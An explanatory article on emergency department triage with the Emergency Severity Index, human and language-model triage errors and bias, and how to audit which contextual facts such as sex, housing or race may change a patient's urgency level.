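# Which contextual information clinical language models should and should not respond to

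## How urgency is assigned and where language models come in

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this soon after a patient arrives, before a doctor has made a diagnosis. The nurse assigns a level of urgency, called acuity, which largely determines who waits. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now used for similar judgments. Hospitals are trying them as support for staff, and members of the public ask them whether a symptom can wait. The text these models work from usually includes more than present symptoms, vital signs and examination findings. Everything else is contextual information, such as the patient's age, race, housing or insurance, an old diagnosis in the record, or a relative's opinion.

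A 58-year-old woman has had nausea, unusual tiredness and a dull ache under the breastbone for two hours. Her heart rate is 94 beats a minute, her breathing rate is 18 breaths a minute, and her oxygen saturation is 97%. A second version of the case adds only that she "lives in a homeless shelter". Someone could argue that this detail justifies a different answer from a model, because people without housing often go without treatment and so may be sicker than they look. Someone else could reply that her symptoms are the same wherever she sleeps. Hardly anyone would object to a different answer if the added words were "had a heart attack last year". Explaining the difference between these phrases requires knowing what an urgency level measures and how people assign it.

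### The Emergency Severity Index

About 94% of US emergency departments assign acuity with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the current guide to the scale. The scale runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5, the least urgent. The nurse works through four decision points in a fixed order but needs only the first one or two for the sickest patients.

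Decision point A is whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, emergency drugs or a blood transfusion. If so, the level is 1. Diagnostic tests do not count as interventions, so a stable patient who needs an urgent brain scan for a suspected stroke goes on to the next decision point.

At decision point B, the nurse looks for patients who cannot safely wait and assigns them level 2. These include patients in a high-risk situation, meaning they could easily deteriorate or have symptoms of a condition that needs treatment quickly. They also include patients with new confusion, lethargy or disorientation, and those in severe pain or distress, whether physical or psychological.

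Everyone else is presumably stable. At decision point C, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the department will use before someone can decide where the patient goes next. Blood and urine tests together count as one type, and an X-ray counts as another. Oral medicines, crutches and the physical examination don't count. The nurse assigns level 3 for two or more types, level 4 for one, and level 5 for none.

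At decision point D, the nurse checks that result against the vital signs. For an adult, the limits are a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If a patient crosses any of these limits, the nurse must reconsider the level, but it does not change automatically. In one of the handbook's worked cases, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain and vomiting has a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal signs, and stays at level 3. In another, a 28-year-old with abdominal pain has a heart rate of 120, low blood pressure and a last period eight weeks ago. She moves up to level 2 because she may be bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy.

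Nurses use judgment throughout triage, but it matters most in choosing between levels 2 and 3, because assigning level 2 depends on the nurse's opinion of what might happen to the patient rather than a count of expected resources. The rule on pain also requires judgment. A score of 7 out of 10 or more is a reason to consider level 2, but a patient with an injured limb and pain of 10 can wait if nerves and circulation are intact, while a patient with equal pain from a sickle cell crisis should not. Studies cited by the Emergency Nurses Association found that nurses were accurate about 43% of the time at decision point B, compared with 59% for ESI levels overall.

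The woman with the ache is on the border between levels 2 and 3. Cardiac events can present as nausea and fatigue, and a nurse who suspects one will assign level 2. A nurse who does not will expect her to need blood tests and an electrocardiogram, which are two types of resource, and will assign level 3. Her vital signs are within the limits, so decision point D will not correct a mistake. Since no measurement settles which level is right, a phrase about where she lives could easily change the one she is assigned.

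A patient's medical context should inform the urgency level. The handbook describes a 72-year-old with advanced lung disease and an infected cat bite, whose fast breathing and low oxygen look normal for her. She takes an inhaled steroid, which can weaken the body's response to infection, so the nurse should consider sepsis and raise her from level 3 to level 2. Crowding should not affect the level. Nurses had tended to assign levels to fit the beds available, and the association removed two questions from decision point B partly to discourage this.

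### Undertriage, overtriage and human error

A nurse or a model undertriages a patient by assigning less urgency than the patient needs by some reference standard, and overtriages by assigning more. Undertriage harms the patient being assessed. Someone with a stroke, for example, waits while treatment becomes less effective. Overtriage mostly harms other patients, who wait longer because a bed or a scanner went to someone who could have waited. Trauma systems account for this difference by aiming for at most 5% undertriage while accepting up to 35% overtriage (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*).

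The largest study of how often nurses err in triage is *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). It covered 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments of one Californian health system between 2016 and 2020, when those departments used the previous version of the ESI. Sax and colleagues judged the assigned levels by the care patients later received. A level 3 patient counted as undertriaged if staff later gave a critical intervention, such as mechanical ventilation or certain emergency drugs. A level 2 or 3 patient counted as overtriaged if staff used fewer than two types of resource.

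By these definitions, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. The undertriage rate is low partly because few patients are critically ill, but nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who needed a critical intervention.

A standard that relies on hindsight can count a nurse's correct decision as an error. For example, a sudden, severe headache warrants level 2 under the ESI because it may signal bleeding around the brain. If a single scan rules that out and the patient goes home, the visit counts as overtriage even though the nurse followed the rules. The records also captured pain and distress poorly, and either can justify level 2.

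In *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, a later analysis of nearly the same visits, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) estimated the delays associated with these errors. Undertriaged patients with serious illness waited 8 minutes longer for care than similar patients who were triaged correctly. Overtriaged patients with minor problems waited 3 minutes longer than similar patients who were triaged correctly, and spent 42 more minutes in the department. These are averages over every kind of illness, and an 8-minute delay matters more in some emergencies than in others.

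After adjusting for vital signs, other illnesses and other factors, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients and a 4.6% higher relative risk of overtriage. Black men had a 41.0% higher relative risk of undertriage than White women. Since both errors were more common among Black patients, the results suggest that nurses sorted them less accurately, as well as sometimes rating them too low. But the overtriage figure depends on how many tests doctors ordered. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients with the same complaint, the data will show more overtriage for them even if nurses triage both groups equally accurately.

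Findings for other groups vary between studies. Citing earlier research, the Emergency Nurses Association warns that nurses undertriage older people, but in the Californian data patients aged 80 and over had a third lower risk of undertriage than those under 30. Findings on language also conflict. Adults in the Californian cohort whose first language was not English were undertriaged slightly less often. But Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain (2025), in *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine*, found that children whose families preferred Spanish had 1.6 times the odds of undertriage.

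Error rates also depend heavily on the complaint. HealthDay (2026) reports a study by Jennifer Hoffmann and colleagues of 78,411 visits by children with behavioral health symptoms to 15 US emergency departments. Where the data were complete, nurses triaged only 34.4% of the visits correctly, overtriaged 57.1% and undertriaged 8.5%. ALiEM's *Mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI*, a summary of the same study for emergency physicians, reports that nurses put 83.5% of the visits at level 2. The scale therefore hardly separated these children. The odds of undertriage were still higher for Hispanic children (1.46 times) and Black children (1.28 times).

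These records can't show that race itself affected a nurse's decision, because patients of different races may also arrive with different illnesses and histories of care. An experiment reported in *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of race. Researchers filmed four triage cases, each with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor, and randomly chose which version of each case a nurse would see. The correct triage levels came from the ESI handbook. The 191 nurses undertriaged the Hispanic actors in 24% of cases, the Black actors in 22% and the White actors in 18%. Those raw differences could easily be due to chance. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic as for White actors, with a confidence interval that only just excludes no difference (1.002 to 2.82), and the result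 for Black actors remained inconclusive. Only 24% of the invited nurses responded, so the evidence of bias is only suggestive.

### Two settings for language models

Language models judge urgency in two settings and receive different text in each. In the hospital, a model supports staff who are already with the patient. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) used typical triage records, which contain vital signs, a pain score from the patient and a few words of free text on the main complaint. Fuller systems may also receive a narrative of the illness and parts of the medical history.

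At home, the patient or a relative types the description, usually without measurements, and decides what to include. The answer also differs, because a person at home needs to know where to go and how soon. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of such advice, uses four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and go to the emergency department now.

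Gaber and colleagues compared the two kinds of input on 2,000 real emergency cases. One version contained personal details and the history of the illness, and the other added the first vital signs. Adding vital signs raised exact agreement with the recorded ESI level by only 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points in the four systems they tested, all of which used Claude models that are now old. The narrative therefore supplied most of the information those systems could use, and it also contains most of the contextual information. The recorded levels were an unreliable standard, because they came from a hospital database whose labels, as Lee and colleagues point out, are nurses' first assessments and include their errors.

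When models advise patients, the urgency they assign also depends on the form of the answer. Linzmayer and colleagues gave 12 models 527 cases with a clear correct urgency level, first as a multiple-choice question and then as an ordinary conversation, from which a second model inferred the urgency of the advice. Every model undertriaged more often in conversation. The undertriage rate of Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model on the multiple-choice version, rose from 7.1% to 25.6%. An auditor who tests only the urgency label may therefore miss much of what a model would tell a patient.

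By late 2026 the public was using these models far more widely than emergency departments were. Millions of people ask chatbots health questions every day, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center report (Yam, 2026), lists diagnosing themselves among the reasons. The input is also getting more detailed, since US users of ChatGPT can now connect their medical records (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

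Telephone lines fall somewhere between the two settings. Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina sites (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). In the pilot, the share of calls that went directly to a triage nurse fell by nearly two-thirds.

Language models in emergency departments are mostly still in trials. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes how doctors and researchers piloted SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in a large referral hospital. The pilot went safely, but clinicians used the system less and less over the four weeks. The wider field of AI triage, which includes older statistical models, has produced more results. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial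 intelligence*, summarizes a study in which nurses with an AI tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and found that models ranked patients by risk well, but that there was too little evidence on patient outcomes or on performance at the cut-offs used to make decisions. They want equity audits before any routine use.

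### The counterfactual pair

A basic tool for such an audit is the counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one case that differ only in a single piece of context. The auditor submits both to the model and compares the urgency levels it assigns. The filmed triage cases apply the same idea to people, but each nurse saw only one version of a case, and two actors never differ in ethnicity alone. With a model, the auditor can keep every other word identical and submit the two versions separately, so that neither answer influences the other. Lee and colleagues made 12 versions of each triage record in this way, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups.

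If the model assigns the woman with the ache level 2 in the plain version and level 3 when the note mentions the shelter, that is a downward shift, toward less urgency. The opposite change is an upward shift. Neither shift shows which answer is wrong. If emergency physicians agree that she needs level 2, the model undertriaged the version that mentions the shelter. If they agree on level 3, the model overtriaged the plain version and reached the right level only when the note mentioned her housing, so its correct answer is little reason to trust it. A model that assigns level 4 to both versions shows no shift, but both answers are wrong. An auditor can call an answer undertriage or overtriage only with a reference standard for the case, and can call the shift itself a fault only with a reason why housing should not affect urgency.

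## Sorting contextual information by its bearing on urgency

The auditor needs that reason before running a test, and can look for it by asking which decision a fact informs, how much it changes the probability of a time-critical illness in a patient with these findings, and whether the change is large enough to justify a different urgency level. These questions won't settle every case, but clinicians can answer them more easily than the vague question of whether housing or sex is "relevant".

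### Naming the decision

A fact can matter to a patient's care without affecting how soon that care should start. Suppose a man with an infected leg sleeps in a shelter. His doctor needs to know this before discharging him with tablets and instructions to rest, and may admit him to the hospital instead. But a triage nurse can't judge from his housing how fast the infection is spreading. The Emergency Nurses Association also separates acuity from what happens to the patient later. A patient with dangerously low blood sugar or a severe allergic reaction may go home the same day, but the nurse should still assign level 1.

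Some facts change the likely diagnosis but not the urgency. Sudden, severe pain in the groin or lower abdomen may mean a twisted testicle in a man, and a twisted ovary or an ectopic pregnancy in a woman. The doctor looks for different conditions depending on the patient's sex, but all three need attention quickly. Urgency can also be clear before the diagnosis is. For example, a patient on chemotherapy who has a fever belongs in level 2 before anyone knows where the infection is.

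Models that advise people at home often give a single answer covering both how soon someone needs care and where to get it. Someone without a regular doctor may have to go to an emergency department to be seen within 48 hours. Insurance or access to a doctor can therefore justify different advice about where to go, but not about how soon. Auditors should score the two parts separately so that they don't mistake a sensible change of place for a change in urgency.

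### How much a fact must change the risk

Let Y be an illness that needs time-critical care, X the clinical findings and C the added fact. P(Y | X) is the probability of such an illness among patients with these findings, and P(Y | X, C) is the probability among those of them to whom the fact also applies. If the two are equal, the fact gives no reason to change the urgency level, even if it predicts illness in the general population. For example, age predicts heart attacks, but once an electrocardiogram clearly shows one, knowing the patient's age barely changes the probability.

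Even if the two probabilities differ, the right level may be the same. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without being certain. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends their idea to other decisions, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. The choice between levels 2 and 3 has the same form. Call the probability of time-critical illness p, the cost of undertriage U and the cost of overtriage O. Level 3 has an expected cost of p × U, because the patient may be seriously ill. Level 2 has an expected cost of (1 − p) × O, because she may not be. Level 2 is the better choice when

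p × U > (1 − p) × O, which is the same as p > O / (U + O).

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write this threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not.

Suppose clinicians judge undertriage to be 20 times as harmful as overtriage. The cut between levels 2 and 3 is then a risk of 1/21, or about 4.8%. Suppose also that the findings of the 58-year-old woman with the ache give her a 3% chance of a time-critical illness. For 100 patients like her, assigning level 3 does 3 × 20 = 60 units of harm and assigning level 2 does 97, so level 3 is right. If a heart attack last year raises her risk to 8%, the harms become 160 and 92, and level 2 is right. Another patient's findings alone give her a 10% risk, which already puts her in level 2, so a fact that raises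 her risk to 15% leaves her there. Both facts add five percentage points, but only the first should change the model's answer. Likewise, a reassuring fact that lowers a patient's risk from 15% to 10% should leave her in level 2.

An auditor therefore can't label a fact as relevant once for all cases. The strength of evidence is easier to compare in odds, the probability of illness divided by the probability of no illness. Going from 3% to 8% multiplies the odds by about 2.8. Equally strong evidence would take another patient from 0.5% to 1.4%, and a third from 10% to 24%, and neither would cross the cut. Evidence this strong changes the answer only for patients whose other findings put them between about 1.7% and 4.8%. A model that ignores such a fact in an obviously mild or severe case has not made a mistake.

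The cut depends heavily on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. If missing it is 10 times worse, the cut rises to 9.1%, and last year's heart attack would no longer change the woman's level. If it is 50 times worse, the cut falls to 2%, and she would belong in level 2 even without the heart attack. The auditor should therefore fix this ratio before seeing any of the model's answers. Clinicians make this kind of judgment by intuition, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. They may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it is deadly and needs quick action, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. The ratio should likewise differ between dangers. Where several are possible, the auditor can multiply each one's probability by the harm of missing it and add up the results.

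Crowding complicates this rule. When the department is full, each unnecessary level 2 delays more people, so overtriage does more harm. Taken literally, the rule would then give the same patient a less urgent level on a busy night, which the ESI does not allow. It is better to set a single ratio between the harms of undertriage and overtriage for the whole scale, and let staff decide separately who gets the next bed. If the level varied with crowding, staff could no longer tell from it how sick a patient was.

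Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the original rule works only if the probability and the harms are independent. An auditor who defines Y as "the patient will deteriorate", and then includes the chance of deterioration in the harm of undertriage, counts the same harm twice. It is safer to define Y as having an illness that needs prompt treatment, and U as the harm of treating it late. They also note that doctors have not used the model widely, because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they use in practice. An auditor needs less precision than a doctor choosing a treatment, because a panel of clinicians only has to agree which side of the threshold a patient falls on, with and without the fact.

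The rule also assumes that no more information is available, which is seldom true at triage. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a version with two thresholds for that probability. The doctor does nothing further below the lower threshold, treats without more tests above the higher one, and investigates in between. The woman with the ache would need an electrocardiogram, which staff should do within ten minutes when they are concerned about chest pain. An abnormal result would put her in level 2. A language model in this position should ask a question or request the test, and an auditor should not count that as a failure to answer.

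### The main kinds of context

Contextual information falls into four groups, each calling for a different response. Some is evidence of illness, such as a recent transplant in a patient with a fever, and may change the urgency level. Some shows that the history is incomplete. If a patient can't describe her pain because nobody present speaks her language, the right response is to find an interpreter and examine her. Some points to a need for another service, such as a social worker or a bed in a refuge. The rest has no bearing on the patient's care at triage.

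An incomplete history should never reassure anyone, because it can't rule out a danger that the findings suggest. Sometimes it justifies a more urgent triage level. If a patient arrives confused and nobody knows her history, the Emergency Nurses Association tells the nurse to assume that the confusion is new and assign level 2. This rule depends on the confusion, which is a clinical finding, so a missing history would not justify level 2 for someone with a sprained ankle.

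One fact can have several roles. If the woman with the ache lives in a homeless shelter, that may be a reason to ask whether she has missed any medicines and to involve a social worker before she leaves. If she has missed heart medicines for a month, the nurse can use that directly as evidence about her risk. Her housing alone might also bear on her risk, because social conditions can cause illness, but whether to count it is a question of fairness as well as probability.

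*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, allowing identifiers such as race and insurance to change the triage level only if they alter severity or the available history. In the table below, "depends" marks facts that can change the level only in some cases. The last column gives the position in the Emergency Nurses Association's handbook.

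| Context | May it change acuity? | Reason | ESI handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | It changes the risk of many dangerous illnesses, and older patients can be very ill with normal vital signs | At least level 2 for a fever in the first 28 days of life; caution about normal vital signs in older patients |
| Sex | Depends | It sometimes changes the risk of a dangerous illness, and sometimes only the likeliest diagnosis | Close attention to women with possible cardiac events |
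| Pregnancy or recent birth | Yes | It brings dangers of its own, such as heavy bleeding and very high blood pressure | Level 2 for a pregnant patient with chest pain, breathlessness, abdominal pain or headache |
| Immune suppression | Yes | A serious infection may cause few signs | Level 2 for a fever during chemotherapy or after a transplant |
| Recent hospitalization | Depends | A complication or relapse is possible if the stay relates to the present complaint | No general rule |
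| Ambulance arrival | Depends | The crew's findings and treatment are evidence, but the vehicle is not | Arrival by car is no barrier to level 1 |
| Language barrier | Not by itself | The history may be incomplete, so staff should get an interpreter | No rule |
| Delayed care | Depends | The illness may be more advanced, so staff should ask how long it has lasted and what treatment the patient missed | No general rule, but incomplete vaccination can raise the level of a child with a fever |
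| Psychiatric or substance-use history | Depends | Present danger, intoxication or withdrawal counts, but an old diagnosis does not explain a new physical symptom | Level 2 for suicidal, violent or psychotic patients; a warning about bias against patients with these histories |
| Danger at home | Depends | It may mean hidden injury or severe distress, and it affects where the patient can safely go | Domestic violence is an example of a cause of severe distress, which can justify level 2 |
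| Housing | Not by itself | Staff should ask about exposure to cold and missed medicines; otherwise it matters mainly for discharge | No rule |
| Insurance | No | It affects payment and later access to care | No rule |
| Race | No | It stands in for history and conditions that staff can ask about directly | A warning that racial bias makes nurses overlook critical cues |
| Crowding | No | It describes the department, not the patient | The level should reflect the patient's current risk |

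The rule on vaccination shows why delayed care must be judged case by case. A child may have missed vaccines because the family had no doctor, no money or no trust in vaccines. The nurse doesn't need to know which, because the child lacks protection whatever the reason. A model should respond to the missed vaccines and not to the family's income, even though income may help explain why they were missed.

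A model that copies human practice is most likely to go wrong when it handles psychiatric history. Shefer, Henderson and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process of Patients*, interviewed 39 doctors and nurses from four UK hospitals about physical symptoms that staff had wrongly attributed to mental illness. The interviewees described misdiagnoses and delayed treatment. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but a study by Clare Atzema and colleagues, reported in HealthDay's *Depression Tied to Lower Priority of Care in Heart Attack*, gives some idea. Among 6,874 heart attack patients, nurses gave a low priority to 39.1% of those with depression in their charts and 32.7% of the others.

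Patients with a history of depression are not generally healthier than other patients. In US data, emergency departments admitted 21.1% of patients with depression to the hospital and 12% of other patients, according to *Analysis of emergency department visits for all reasons by adults with depression*. For intensive care, the figures were 2.6% and 1.6%. These numbers cover every kind of complaint, so they don't give the risk for a depressed patient with chest pain. A model that lowers the priority because of the diagnosis, for example on the argument that the pain is more likely to come from anxiety, would need evidence about that specific group.

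Race also predicts some dangers, so the "no" in the table needs explaining. The Emergency Nurses Association reports a US maternal death rate of 23.8 per 100,000 live births overall and 55.3 among Black women. But its triage rules for pregnancy don't include race. A pregnant woman with a headache belongs in level 2 whatever her race. A rule that is cautious enough for every patient with the same findings often removes the need for a less precise proxy such as race.

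### When a likelier diagnosis lowers urgency

Sex is one of the hardest entries in the table to apply, because it changes how common many diseases are. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, tested how three models respond to it. Each model received the same complaint of two weeks of constant headache despite painkillers, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and occasional spots in the field of view. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Only the last sentence varied, giving the patient's age and sex or, in one version, age alone. Each model had to return a diagnosis, a severity score and one of three actions: the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Wong submitted every version to each model 30 times and counted how often each model chose the emergency room.

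| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 | Man, 38 | Woman, 38 | Man, 65 | Woman, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 100% | 100% |

For 25-year-olds, all three models recommended emergency care far less often for the woman than for the man, though they rated the symptoms as similarly severe. The difference disappeared at 65. Wong's explanation is that the models diagnosed young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) and then recommended an ordinary appointment, because doctors usually manage IIH outside the hospital. IIH is raised pressure around the brain with no identifiable cause, such as a tumor or clot, and it mainly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini diagnosed it in every run for the women aged 25 and 38,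 but in 77% of runs for the man aged 25 and 27% for the man aged 38.

The diagnosis can't be the whole explanation. Claude diagnosed IIH in 26 of 30 runs for the 38-year-old woman and still recommended emergency care every time. Gemini never recommended it for the 25-year-old woman, even though 26 of its 30 diagnoses mentioned the dangerous alternative, a possible mass. Wong did not test the explanation directly, for instance by giving the model a fixed diagnosis and varying only the patient's sex.

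The models were right that idiopathic intracranial hypertension is more common in young women, and this does affect the probability of something worse. Suppose a dangerous disease is equally common in men and women, while a benign disease with the same symptoms is more common in women. A woman with those symptoms is then less likely than a man with them to have the dangerous disease, because the benign disease adds more women than men to the group with those symptoms. The number of women with the dangerous disease is still the same as the number of men. Women's lower risk justifies a lower urgency level only if it falls below the threshold for the higher level.

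In a study from Berlin, the risk differed greatly between women and men but was far above the 4.8% cut for both. Knoche, Guelsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroimaging outcomes in suspected papilledema*, followed 225 adults who went to emergency departments with suspected papilledema, a swelling of the optic nerve caused by raised pressure in the skull. Doctors confirmed it in 124 of them. The reported percentages imply that about 64 women and 16 men had IIH, while about 21 women and 23 men had another cause, such as a tumor, excess fluid in the brain or a clot. Another cause was therefore present in about 25% of the women and 59% of the men. About 420 women would need to have IIH, instead of 64, for the 21 with a more dangerous cause to bring the women's risk down to the cut.

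Eye specialists had already examined and referred these patients, so Wong's imaginary patient would have a lower risk than they did, though nobody has measured how much lower. Looking at the optic nerve would answer much of the question, so the uncertainty is a reason to examine patients of either sex promptly.

IIH also matters for triage because it can permanently damage sight. The Emergency Nurses Association defines a high-risk patient as one with a potential threat to "life, limb, sight, or organ". The consensus guidelines *Idiopathic intracranial hypertension* (Mollan, Davies and colleagues, 2018) call for a brain scan within 24 hours of finding papilledema, and for imaging of the veins in the same period to exclude a clot. They class IIH in men as atypical and recommend investigating men more extensively, but the 24-hour limit applies to both sexes.

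The best case for treating the sexes differently comes from an eye hospital in South India. Agarwal, Kumar and Arora (2010), in *Clinical profile of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis and the role of imaging*, studied 308 patients whose doctors presumed IIH after a normal CT scan. Further scans found a clot in the veins that drain the brain in 26 of 68 men (38%) and 9 of 240 women (3.8%). If missing a clot is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the risk of a clot alone would put the men above the threshold and the women just below it. But these clots can cause a stroke or death, so missing one may well be worse than that, and at 26 times as bad the women would cross the threshold too. Doctors also ordered extra imaging for men because of their sex, so they were more likely to find clots in them. And a CT scan had already excluded most of the other dangers, which a model can't do from a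 description of symptoms.

*Intracranial hypertension after cerebral venous thrombosis* notes that these clots are more common in women in the wider population. The pill and pregnancy are among the risk factors, so the useful response to a young woman with these symptoms is to ask about both. The models could not ask because Wong's format required an answer in a single turn.

A real difference in disease frequency can lower urgency when it concerns the dangerous illness itself. *The Fast and the Furious*, a review of rapid protocols for low-risk chest pain, describes the Emergency Department Assessment of Chest Pain Score, which gives 6 points for male sex and 2 to 20 for age, so a woman scores lower than a man of the same age with the same symptoms. This use of sex is defensible because the points reflect the risk of heart disease and the protocols also rely on electrocardiograms and blood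 tests. Those results are usually missing at the triage desk, so a model that lowered the triage level of the woman with the ache because women have fewer heart attacks would be using the statistic too early.

Wong goes further and recommends judging urgency by the severity of symptoms, separately from the probability of any diagnosis, which would discard too much relevant information. A fever during chemotherapy is urgent because of the infections it may signal, even if the patient feels fairly well. The models should have based urgency on the combined probability of the dangerous diagnoses, not on the most likely diagnosis.

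It is less clear which of the models' answers were wrong, because Wong did not compare them with clinicians' judgments. The three actions also had no deadlines, and many answers that sent women to a doctor's appointment included a recommendation for prompt or urgent evaluation. A next-day appointment that led to a scan might be good care. In the Berlin study, only one of 225 patients needed urgent surgery, and Knoche and colleagues suggest that stable patients can have an MRI within 24 to 48 hours. If emergency care is only for people who need an operation at once, neither the man nor the woman of 25 clearly belongs there. If it is for anyone who needs a brain scan within about a day, both probably do, so neither standard supports sending only one of them.

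The study tested one set of symptoms and ran the same text 30 times per condition. The runs show how consistently each model answers that text, and they leave little doubt about Claude's gap at age 25. Because they don't represent different patients, they can't show how often young women would get less urgent advice in ordinary use, or whether a different description of the headache would produce the same gap. All three models were also cheaper ones, which Wong chose as the most likely to end up in symptom checkers. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) found a gap in the same direction in two other models, which undertriaged women with chest pain more often than men with chest pain.

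## Information that predicts illness through social conditions

The threshold rule admits any fact that changes the probability of a time-critical illness enough, whatever the reason for the change. Some facts would pass this test because of poverty, poor access to care or past discrimination. Suppose the note on the 58-year-old woman with the ache adds that she "has no regular doctor". People without a doctor are more likely to have untreated high blood pressure or diabetes, which damage the arteries, so her ache is more worrying. They may also have worse outcomes because staff take them less seriously. And their records may make them look healthier than they are, because nobody has written their illnesses down. Hospital records mix these effects, and a model that learned from them could reproduce any of the three.

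There are four main positions on whether such a fact should count. Under strict invariance, it must never change the urgency level. Under the outcome view, it may change the level whenever it helps predict which patients will deteriorate. Under the causal-path view, it may count only to the extent that it has affected the patient's body, and not through how other people treat the patient. Under the priority view, disadvantaged patients should get extra urgency because they have less to fall back on.

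### Accurate predictions of an unequal outcome

The best-known example of the problem is an algorithm that did not use patients' race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this commercial tool, which US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Tools of this type score roughly 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrollment. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with measures of their health.

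Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The developers had trained the program to predict the cost of care, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less because they received less care, so the hospital was wrong to treat spending as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those marked for enrollment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

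They then trained new versions that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Neither version used race as an input. Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores.

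The same problem arises in triage, because ESI levels 3 to 5 depend on the resources a patient is expected to need. If doctors order fewer tests for uninsured patients with the same complaint, a model that accurately predicts the number of tests will assign those patients a less urgent level. Auditors should therefore base their reference standard on the resources a patient's findings warrant, rather than the resources similar patients have received.

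### Strict invariance

The formal idea closest to strict invariance is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced for decisions such as lending and insurance. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let A be the social fact, X the other recorded facts, including the clinical findings, and D the urgency level. D(a′) is the level the patient would have received if A had been a′ instead of a. The condition is

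P(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = d | X = x, A = a)

for every level d and every alternative a′. Both sides describe the same patient, with the same underlying background factors. Only A differs, along with everything that A causes.

Kusner and colleagues argue that an outcome can be recorded correctly and still be a poor basis for a decision. If prejudiced employers keep some people out of work, those people will default on more loans. A lender who relies on the default rate then punishes them a second time for the employers' prejudice. Similarly, if patients without a doctor have worse records because the health system has neglected them, a model that treats them less favorably because of those records adds to the neglect.

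However, the definition gives absurd results when applied literally to triage. Suppose a man with no regular doctor arrives with a severe headache and a blood pressure of 230/130. With a doctor, he would have been on treatment, his pressure would be normal, and he might belong in level 4. Counterfactual fairness requires the model to assign the level he would have received if he had a doctor, so it would have to ignore his blood pressure. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is always fair in their sense if it uses only factors that A does not cause, but few of this man's findings would qualify. Kusner and colleagues recognize that some uses call for a weaker definition that allows for certain effects of A.

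A workable form of strict invariance holds the findings x fixed and changes only the social fact a, requiring that D(x, a) = D(x, a′). A counterfactual pair tests this. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that nobody can say precisely what changing a person's race would involve. Researchers often avoid this problem by changing only what a decision-maker perceives, such as the name on a job application. An auditor who edits one phrase in a note does the same, and so doesn't have to imagine the patient leading a different life.

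Even this weaker rule can harm the people it should protect, because a social fact sometimes changes the meaning of a clinical one. "No known illnesses" is reassuring in the record of someone who sees a doctor every year, but it means almost nothing in the record of someone who has not seen one for ten years. A model that must ignore this difference will underestimate the second patient's risk.

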